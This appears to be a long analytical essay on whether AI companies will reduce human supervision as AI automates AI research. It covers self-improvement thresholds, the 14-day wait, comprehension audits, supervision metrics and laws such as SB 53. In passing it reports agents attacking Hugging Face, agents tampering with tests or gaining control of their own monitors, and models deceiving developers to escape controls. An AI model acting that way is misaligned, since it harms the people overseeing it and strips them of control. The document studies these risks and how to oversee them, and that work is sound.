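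Piper supports the fourth premise by quoting Pachocki's expectation that the present speed of progress "could be sustained into recursive self-improvement". METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is better support, because it describes an increase in speed, while Pachocki describes only the present speed continuing.

Together, the premises make it very likely that people will give less attention to each piece of work. Whether this amounts to less supervision depends on how well the automatic monitors work. Piper has good reason to distrust them but doesn't show that they are inadequate. Her title also claims more than her argument supports. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to have people check a smaller share of the work, but both describe loss of control as a danger they want to avoid.

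Piper also gets the timing wrong. She calls this the plan for "next spring", meaning spring 2027, but the OpenAI target she quotes is a year later. *AI Hacking Is Not the Scariest Part About Anthropic's Claude Mythos*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, makes the stronger claim that the major developers are serious about "taking humans out of the loop entirely". That description fits Elon Musk's remarks about xAI much better than it fits OpenAI, which lists keeping people in the loop among its top priorities.

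Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. He thought a good outcome would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

### Aguirre's objection

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, calls fully autonomous self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". His reason, quoted in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), is that AI works much faster than people do, so research gets faster as AI takes over more of it.

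The speed of agents is a separate problem from their number. A company with too many agents to watch can hire more reviewers, but extra reviewers don't help much if the damage is done before anyone understands what is happening. In an incident at OpenAI that Pistillo and colleagues describe, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. An agent that needs half an hour for a task that takes a person four hours could do 20 hours of human work in those two and a half hours.

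Aguirre also points to Anthropic's figures, in which AI does a growing share of the research, as a sign that full autonomy is getting close. The figures are weaker evidence for that, because people still supervise this work and the last step may be much harder than the earlier ones. His objection to speed doesn't depend on this extrapolation, because people were still in charge during the two and a half hours.

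### Ball's two kinds of recursion

In a November post on his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology helps people make more and better versions of it. For example, smiths used iron tools to make iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and builds its successor by itself, which Ball says has never happened. He thinks AI companies are now doing a great deal of the weak kind and sees almost no evidence of the strong kind.

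Ball works for OpenAI, which would benefit if lawmakers took his advice, but he says he writes for himself. He calls it a bad idea to let AI control the development of its successors with little practical human oversight, and he wants laws worldwide to prevent this. He worries that people who fear strong recursion will also ban the weak kind, and lose new medicines and better safety research as a result.

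The distinction is useful against anyone who treats 26% as proof that RSI has arrived, but part of Ball's evidence for it is less convincing. METR found that Anthropic's models are improving faster on "well-specified tasks". Ball suspects that people often do the specifying, which would make this weak recursion. But METR was describing the tests it used to measure the models, not how Anthropic organises its research. METR's interviews support him better, because Anthropic's researchers said that they mainly use AI as an assistant.

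Weak recursion can also erode supervision because AI, unlike a smith's iron, can be used to inspect the next batch of work. An engineer might tell an agent exactly what she wants, then approve its code without reading it because a second agent has checked it. That counts as weak recursion by Ball's definition. Piper's argument requires only that many engineers work this way. Ball expects that weak recursion could improve frontier models faster than ever over the next year or so, which is partly why he supports having outside evaluators inside the largest companies.

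### Moving people to higher-level decisions

Another reply is that people will stop checking details and instead decide what matters. OpenAI says its staff already do this when they set research priorities. Pistillo and colleagues, among the sharper critics of automation, agree that companies have handed over decisions less than any other part of the work. This is hard to reconcile with their summary, where they infer from the 26% figure that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and deployment decisions. The figure doesn't show that the tasks included any such decisions, and a task that AI "leads" still needs a person's approval.

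There are early signs that people are playing a smaller part in AI research. Anthropic wrote of one project in which agents designed every experiment that setting the direction was "the only meaningful role a human played". Pistillo and colleagues point out that once agents also help set the direction, people may no longer know the goals of the research or the reasons for them.

A higher-level decision is also only as good as the information behind it. Conitzer compares the person at the top to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk", and doubts that the judge would ever overrule it. If experienced judges defer to a simple system on a familiar question, people will find it much harder to resist a superhuman AI that argues for building an even more capable one. At the extreme, he suggests, asking people for guidance might be like asking a dog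 whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can tell you whether it wants dinner or a walk, but it can't understand that question.

The analogy is about AI far more capable than today's. Research leaders at OpenAI can still understand a choice between two training runs, especially if they have recently done such work themselves. That may not last, given evidence that people lose skills when AI does the work for them.

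The companies also attach conditions to going further. OpenAI says people must be able to keep control, and Anthropic offers to slow down if its rivals verifiably do the same. These conditions weaken the charge that the companies intend to give up control whatever happens. But OpenAI states no test for whether people can keep control, and Anthropic can continue under its condition for as long as anyone else does. Neither condition prevents the gradual loss of supervision that Piper describes.

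### Human checking as the cost

If an agent does a day's work for $20 and an engineer who costs $150 an hour spends two hours checking it, the checking costs $300, or 94% of the total. A buyer who wants cheaper work has to look at the checking first, because halving it saves $150 and halving the agent's price saves only $10.

Pistillo and colleagues make a similar argument about the AI companies' own research. They argue that once agents do most of the work, the remaining human steps become "bottlenecks", and removing each one brings a bigger gain than removing the one before. For example, they quote Anthropic's report that "Claude sessions amount to around 80% idly waiting for human input". Without that waiting, the same sessions would take a fifth of the time. They also cite the companies' expectation that an early advantage could grow into a lasting lead, which makes every delay matter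 more.

Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed had made the same prediction a year earlier. A professor in China said people would become the bottleneck and "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". A scientist at a frontier company called human time a key constraint on progress, one that would disappear once models could evaluate their own answers. The scientist was talking about speed, but a model that evaluates its own answers is also doing a job that a supervisor used to do.

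Their criticism is about what companies do with AI in their own laboratories. It doesn't address whether outside customers and investors pay for freedom from supervision. The best evidence on that comes from the sellers. Mirendil's investors, for example, advertised progress "without human intervention". An investor who believes this is paying for research that doesn't have to wait for people. People could still check that research, but the faster the agents work, the harder it becomes to check the work without slowing it down.

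Only some of the waiting counted in Anthropic's 80% figure is for a person to check or approve something, and the figure doesn't show how much. A session may also be waiting because the user has gone to lunch, or because the agent needs a fact that only the user knows. An idle session costs little, so reducing the waiting would mostly save time.

Some buyers want supervision, which is presumably why Noeri promises them human approval of every change. Human checking can also be wasteful, because if an automatic test catches every fault that a tired reviewer would have caught, removing the reviewer saves money without letting more faults through.

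A company that makes this argument should be able to show that the test works. Like Mitchell and colleagues, Pistillo and colleagues propose planting faults and counting how many go undetected. Apollo Research has run such tests on monitors made by Anthropic and OpenAI, so it has a professional interest in more of them. But Apollo knows of no published test of the human reviewers, and Anthropic acknowledges that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review. Until someone tests the reviewers, the companies can't say how much safety they are giving up to save time.

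### Self-improvement as marketing

In June 2026, the technology site Techzine reviewed Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and found no evidence in it that AI was improving itself. Anthropic listed facts such as the eightfold rise in code per engineer, but Techzine saw nothing connecting them to a model that builds its successor. It argued that the most useful recent advances were human inventions, such as reasoning models and the software that connects models to outside tools and data.

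Techzine also saw a motive for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public and could gain from rules that made it harder for others to develop frontier models. In its view, the companies were either rushing towards a danger they were right to fear, or voicing unjustified fears that mostly served to make the technology look powerful to the public and future investors.

Others have been suspicious of the vocabulary. In September, when OpenAI published two pieces about RSI on the same day, Simon Willison (2026) wrote, "I think it's their new AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the older name for the industry's goal, and companies have defined it in many ways. Willison noticed that one of the pieces didn't explain what RSI stood for.

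In a June post that Willison (2026) reproduced, the programmer Jeremy Howard complained that Anthropic was warning about self-improvement while using its best model for its own frontier research and restricting others who tried to do the same. Howard argued that a lab that really wanted to slow things down would bar its own researchers from using its top model on frontier AI and give everyone else access. He wrote that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. That doesn't follow, since a rival could use the model to build a better one, but his charge of inconsistency doesn't depend on the proposal. Howard himself wants to open up self-improvement rather than slow it down.

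Conitzer doubts that any company would choose to advertise how damaging its product could be. But a warning that a product is dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and investors may pay more attention to the power. His stronger argument is that earlier warnings about cybersecurity, which many people also dismissed as hype, turned out to be justified. He also describes a small experiment in which he asked a chatbot, as an ordinary user, to train a language model from scratch, and it did so without further help. The model was poor, partly because the chatbot had little computing power. He doesn't claim the experiment shows that AI can build a better successor, but it does show that AI can carry out many of the necessary steps.

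In the article Techzine attacked, Anthropic also limited its claims about recursive improvement, which an advertiser would probably not have done. It wrote that achieving recursive improvement "does not suggest an immediate change in how industrial production occurs", and that most people's lives would keep changing at the pace of slower processes, such as elections and drug trials.

People inside the companies act as if the story is more than a pitch to investors. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reports that many staff expect AI to take over their own jobs soon. Conitzer recounts that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Coxon had no obvious reason to help sell the technology, though his resignation doesn't prove that he is right about it.

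Techzine was right that no model had built its own successor, and none has since. Its claim that no evidence linked chatbots to self-improvement was too strong even in June, because AlphaEvolve had made Gemini's training slightly faster a year earlier. The evidence has grown since then, particularly with METR's assessment. Anthropic has also told investors, in an amended prospectus that Ball quotes, that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. A company's motive to impress investors is strongest in a prospectus, but investors can also sue over misleading statements in it.

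### Whether the plan and the hype can both be real

Even if talk of self-improvement is advertising, the fear that companies will stop supervising their AI would be pointless only if the companies neither believed the advertising nor acted on it. Their spending makes that unlikely. OpenAI hired Lilian Weng, a co-founder of another AI company, to lead its work on recursive self-improvement, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Anthropic also pays for tens of thousands of agents that outsiders never see.

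Techzine's two possibilities, justified fear and publicity, can both be true, because a company can have a commercial motive for saying something true. Anthropic may talk about AI that builds AI because it impresses investors, and also be handing its research over to Claude.

The companies could also be exaggerating what their AI can do and still be reducing supervision. Whether the AI is as capable as they claim and whether people are checking less of its work are separate questions, so all four combinations of answers are possible.

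| | People stop checking most of the work | People keep checking it |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do the research well | Fast progress that few people understand | Slower progress that people can follow |
| AI can't yet do it well | Poor research with faults that nobody notices | An exaggerated claim that does little harm |

Techzine's scepticism is reassuring only if the last combination is the real one. Piper fears fast progress that few people understand, but her complaint about supervision and Techzine's about exaggeration would both be justified if companies stopped checking the work of agents that weren't ready. Companies can cut back on checking without an intelligence explosion, as the software company did when it handed much of its code review to AI.

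Exaggerating what agents can do could make supervision worse. A manager who believes an agent is as good as her best engineer will check it less than one who knows how often it fails. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need to be able to build a successor to do damage.

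## What company commitments and laws require

An AI company can check less of its agents' work without telling anyone, unless it has promised not to or a law forbids it. A promise helps only if outsiders can tell when it applies and whether the company has kept it, and if breaking it has consequences. Most existing promises fail to meet at least one of these conditions, especially for models that a company uses only in its own research.

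### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes what the company plans to do as its models become more dangerous. One of its thresholds is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains this as the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

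People can accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed this threshold. "Two years of progress" depends on which earlier years one uses for comparison, and "attributable to AI" has at least two meanings. METR roughly guessed that Anthropic's pace had doubled, and that it would have risen by a factor of 1.2 without AI. On these figures, Anthropic has met the threshold if the pace only has to double with AI as the main cause, but not if AI has to double the pace by itself, because AI has multiplied it by about 1.7.

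METR said it was plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the line. In a post that thezvi quotes, Ajeya Cotra said she thought the company had crossed it.

Anthropic told investors in early November that it might "imminently" meet its AI self-improvement threshold. The company had not found that any current model exceeded the threshold and was still evaluating the data, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report on the amended share-offering filing. Anthropic also admitted that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration promptly and might miss one again. This is a serious weakness because the company applies the threshold to itself.

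The same filing presents the acceleration as a reason to buy the shares. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports Anthropic's statements that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September, and that the computing power it devotes to its own use of Claude "compounds these gains". Each month since April, that use would have cost more at customer prices than the company's staff, excluding pay in shares. A company could honestly tell investors both that AI speeds up its research and that this is dangerous, but its managers then have to judge whether a trend they advertise has gone too far.

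Anthropic does not have to stop if it crosses the threshold. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, relies on regular risk reports, a published roadmap of safety work, and points at which senior executives, the board or the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can veto a big advance in capabilities. Because Anthropic can change the policy at any time, thezvi calls it a plan of action and "not a set of commitments" in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Embarrassment would be the most likely penalty if Anthropic crossed the threshold without the promised safeguards.

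### The 14-day wait

Amodei (2026) set out Anthropic's latest position on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but thinks companies must slow down enough to develop AI safely. Anthropic will now wait 14 days after it finishes training a new frontier model before letting it contribute to capabilities research, though safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own wait could grow.

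The wait delays research by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model makes research 15% faster. The company then loses less than two days of progress by waiting 14 days, and about ten by waiting 75. If the new model would double the speed of research, the losses are 7 days and about 37. The rule therefore slows a company most when its models are improving fastest, which is when supervisors most need the time.

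A wait also limits how often the loop can repeat. If each model must wait 14 days before it helps build the next, there can be at most 26 generations a year, compared with four to six if the wait is 60 to 90 days. No company trains frontier models nearly that often, so for now the shorter wait mainly gives people two weeks to study the new model. That may not be enough, since OpenAI took about ten weeks to understand what its agents' message board meant.

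Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer absurdly small. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that a runaway loop would need six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level. One 14-day wait per generation would total 84 days, and waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months.

Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. It had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if safety work has not progressed enough by January.

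Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start. Anthropic also decides for itself which research counts as safety work and is exempt from the 14-day rule. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic moved something in its schedule, because the prospectus filed in October already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Outsiders could check both promises if Anthropic showed them its training schedule and its records of who used the new model for what.

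### OpenAI's self-improvement category

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version tracks "AI self-improvement" as one of three categories of severe risk, alongside cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and sets two thresholds for it.

A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI must then have strong protection against theft of the model. A model reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would conclude that this had happened if it had a superhuman research agent, or if a model sped up progress so that, for several months, each generation's worth of improvement took a fifth of the time it took in 2024. At Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development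 until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's threshold is lower, at a factor of two instead of five, but reaching OpenAI's has the stronger consequence. A company could quadruple its pace without having to stop under either policy. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a model has reached a threshold, and it may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

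Precise thresholds also have a drawback. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues (and quoted by Bodkin and colleagues) thought that the more concrete a red line became, the less connected it was to the intelligence explosion people were worried about. OpenAI can measure whether models arrive five times faster, but its staff might lose track of their agents' work long before that happens.

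In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before large training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. A company must make this argument before it starts, whereas under a threshold it can go ahead until somebody shows that a model is dangerous.

The rule would be much stricter if someone independent could reject the company's argument. But the company can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so it would have to predict the model's abilities and show that its precautions would work even if the prediction was wrong. Bodkin and colleagues cite a proposed way to argue that a company can safely deploy a powerful model that might be misaligned, because the company's controls would hold even if the model tried to subvert them. They know of no case in which anyone has demonstrated this.

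### Evaluators inside the companies

Many of these promises would be easier to believe if outsiders worked inside the companies. In September, Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators with "employee-like access" to assess its safety practices independently, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with the evaluators. He also points out that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several AI companies signed in September, advocated similar steps across the industry.

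METR's eleven-week project at Anthropic was separate and began earlier, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat. It still suggests that an evaluator can learn a lot at a company, though the public may hear little of it if the company can redact the report.

The access may also be narrower than promised. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomes the commitments but writes that the companies are not giving evaluators everything an employee could see, because they want to protect their intellectual property. Even full access would not give evaluators the power to stop the work when they see a problem. To give them that power, company rules or a law would have to specify what happens when an evaluator objects.

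Outside evaluators need standards of their own. Bodkin and colleagues describe AEF-1, a voluntary checklist that evaluators can use to show they had enough independence and access. It covers access to AI systems, data and documents, but doesn't require access to the development process or the people who run it. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of outside assurance. From the second level up, auditors would spend months at a company and could interview its staff. Auditors could learn from these interviews how the company's procedures work in practice, but wouldn't necessarily test whether the staff understand what their agents have built.

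### How a comprehension audit would work

Bodkin and colleagues' comprehension audits would test that. Each audit covers a "contribution", which could be a finished experiment and its conclusions, a change to how the company trains models, or a new dataset. A contribution may include hundreds of code changes or the work of hundreds of agents. The person who directed the work and accepted its results is responsible for all of it, however little she did by hand.

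1. Independent auditors follow the company's research and choose an important contribution.
2. They study it, and may then call a meeting with the people responsible for it.
3. Those people explain the work without help from AI.
4. The auditors grade the explanation, and the team can appeal.
5. If the grade is too low, the team stops developing the contribution, and the company holds back any release that depends on it, until the team has put the problem right.

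The auditors ask for a deeper understanding of some parts of the work than of others. If agents designed a new mixture of training data, for example, the team would need to thoroughly understand why the mixture looks as it does, what the code does and how the agents arrived at it. The team would also need to be familiar with the main results and their analysis, but could know much less about the trained model's inner workings.

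If there is a pattern of failures, the company suspends the unit's right to release anything, withdraws the affected releases and adds safeguards until the pattern ends.

The auditors look only at a sample, which limits the work involved. If a team can't explain a fifth of its work, ten random audits have an 89% chance of finding at least one contribution it can't explain. But if auditors examine one contribution in twenty, they have a 95% chance of missing any particular bad one. Audits are therefore much better at revealing that a team no longer understands part of its work than at finding an individual piece of sabotage.

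A team might also ask an AI to explain the work to them the night before the audit. That would be a problem if people memorised the answers, but less of a problem if they came to understand the work. Finding auditors is a harder practical problem, because they have to know enough about frontier research to recognise a bluff, and most people who do already work for one of the companies.

Bodkin and colleagues note that other industries already test the people responsible for dangerous or important systems, such as nuclear operators, drug manufacturers and those who certify financial statements. They add that these people work with systems whose principles are well understood, while nobody fully understands a frontier model. As far as they know, no published scheme for overseeing frontier AI yet makes further development depend on staff showing that they understand the models.

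### Figures that would show supervision slipping

Audits examine individual pieces of work. Chan and colleagues propose that companies also track metrics on their research as a whole. The table lists the metrics most relevant to supervision. Its warning signs are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

| What the company records | A possible warning sign | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | AI recommends which models to release, and managers always agree | Low |
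| How researchers spend their time | Hours spent checking fall while the agents' output rises | Low |
| What AI systems have permission to do | Agents gain the right to change their own monitors | Low |
| Attempts by AI to subvert the research | Agents repeatedly tamper with tests | Medium |
| Past faults and who had reviewed them | Serious faults take longer to discover | High |

No single figure is enough to judge the risk. Greater use of AI for important decisions might be harmless if the AI is reliable, but Chan and colleagues would be much more concerned if faults in its work were also increasing. They suggest that governments collect some of these figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals, which would give companies less reason to withhold the figures as trade secrets.

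Bodkin and colleagues object that nobody has said at what value a company should stop. Anthropic and OpenAI publish several figures of this kind but set no limits for them. A government told that hours of checking per agent had halved would know that supervision had fallen, but would still have to decide what to do.

### Which laws reach internal use

A law can make a company's promise enforceable, but many AI rules apply only once a company releases a model. A company that uses its best research model only internally could avoid those rules while that model builds the next one.

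The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models may not cover a model that a company uses only to build its successor. They apply to models on the European market, and the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before release. Yet the act's preamble lists models "training other models" among the risks that lawmakers should consider. The act also requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, but Bodkin and colleagues note that it doesn't specify how much understanding is enough. It classifies systems as high-risk mostly by their use, such as hiring or lending, and building AI is not one of the listed uses.

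The EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the act, goes further. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to assess severe risks, including loss of control, while they are still developing a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, and Meta refused. But the code builds on duties for models that reach the market, so it offers little protection against models that companies never put on the market.

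California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers internal use more directly. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public cannot see these summaries.

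| Rules | What begins with release | What reaches internal use |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Most duties for general-purpose models | Little, if the company never releases the model |
| EU code of practice | A safety report on the model | Risk assessment during development, for models headed for the market |
| California's SB 53 | A public report on each new frontier model | The published framework, summaries for the state and reports of some incidents |

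SB 53 requires a company to publish its own framework and follow it, but sets no minimum level of human supervision. Because the company must follow whatever it publishes, it has a reason to promise less. Anthropic has written a separate compliance framework for the law alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who complains that this framework is weaker and contains "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". If he is right, Anthropic can satisfy the law by describing how it manages internal risk without committing to any specific limit.

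The law's incident reporting rules are also narrow. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, but most of the incidents that count involve injury, death or catastrophic harm. An incident can also count if a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified, because it injured nobody and OpenAI found little evidence that its agents had tried to deceive human reviewers.

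California's law covers internal use of AI in more detail than the EU's, but its penalties are far weaker. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), so it takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at that rate of sales.

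New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach closely, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers and read what they submit.

Amodei wants federal law to go beyond all of these. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he called for mandatory tests covering automated research, cyberattacks and biological weapons. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, his November principles add embedded evaluators, the speed limit on self-improvement and a power to block the training of models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities. The power to block training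 matters most for internal use, because it would apply before there was a model to release.

### A named supervisor

An article in the National Law Review suggests borrowing an idea from financial regulation. Brokerage firms have to supervise the automated systems they use and name the people responsible. If a trading program goes wrong, the firm can't escape liability by blaming the software.

An AI company could similarly make a senior person responsible for each highly autonomous system, with the authority to pause it and enough understanding to know when to. Written procedures would set out how the company monitors the system, when someone must review its work, and who does the review. A model that drafts emails would need little of this, but one that can modify itself or build its successor would need documented human approval first.

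Making a single person responsible might have helped at OpenAI, where several groups of staff each knew only part of what the agents were doing before the attack on Hugging Face. That person would have had a strong reason to put the facts together.

Naming someone to answer for AI agents doesn't give her more time to supervise them, though. If she has thousands of agents and sees only summaries of their work, she may just end up taking the blame when something goes wrong. The proposal would work better alongside comprehension audits, which could test whether she understands the systems she is responsible for.

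### Objections to stricter rules

The most obvious objection to delay is that if AI research leads to better medicines, people who would have lived will die while companies wait. This is one of the reasons Amodei, who started out as a biologist looking for treatments, rejects a full pause. It is a much weaker argument against a short wait before a new model builds its successor, because doctors and biologists could use the new model in the meantime. They would lose only the added benefits of getting a still better model sooner.

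Foreign competition is harder to dismiss. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead if Chinese companies don't slow down. He answers that the United States can take reasonable precautions because it can protect its lead in other ways, mainly by restricting exports of advanced chips. He also wants international coordination, and praises the new US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents. Export controls may give American companies more time, but they don't make Chinese companies supervise their own agents, so they aren't enough without some international agreement.

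Dean Ball fears that rules could also restrict ordinary uses of AI, such as engineers writing code with it. Amodei's waiting period largely avoids this because it applies only to the newest frontier models and to research on capabilities, so an engineer could keep working with last month's model. The boundary between capabilities and safety research would still be a problem, because a company could cite Pachocki's view that alignment advances with general progress in AI and describe much of its research as safety work.

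According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video startup Argil, argues that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but never about controlling the officials who could switch it off. He also argues that big companies would write rules only they could afford to follow. Courts and appeals could limit the officials' power. The worry about big companies is reasonable, but rules that apply only to frontier developers put the cost on the incumbents and exempt startups that aren't training frontier models.

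Some evidence supports suspicion of Anthropic in particular. The company shared a draft federal bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law, and Calvin thought the bill made it enormously difficult for the government to block a dangerous model. Amodei now says that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the federal law should not protect companies from being sued. Lawmakers can hold him to these positions by comparing the next draft with his essay.

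Support for slowing down is also far from universal. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Amodei's September call to pace development, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed with it. In thezvi's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's October prospectus made most of the slowdown depend on the whole industry joining in. The six-week delay and the 14-day wait are small exceptions that Anthropic made on its own, and it can end either at any time.
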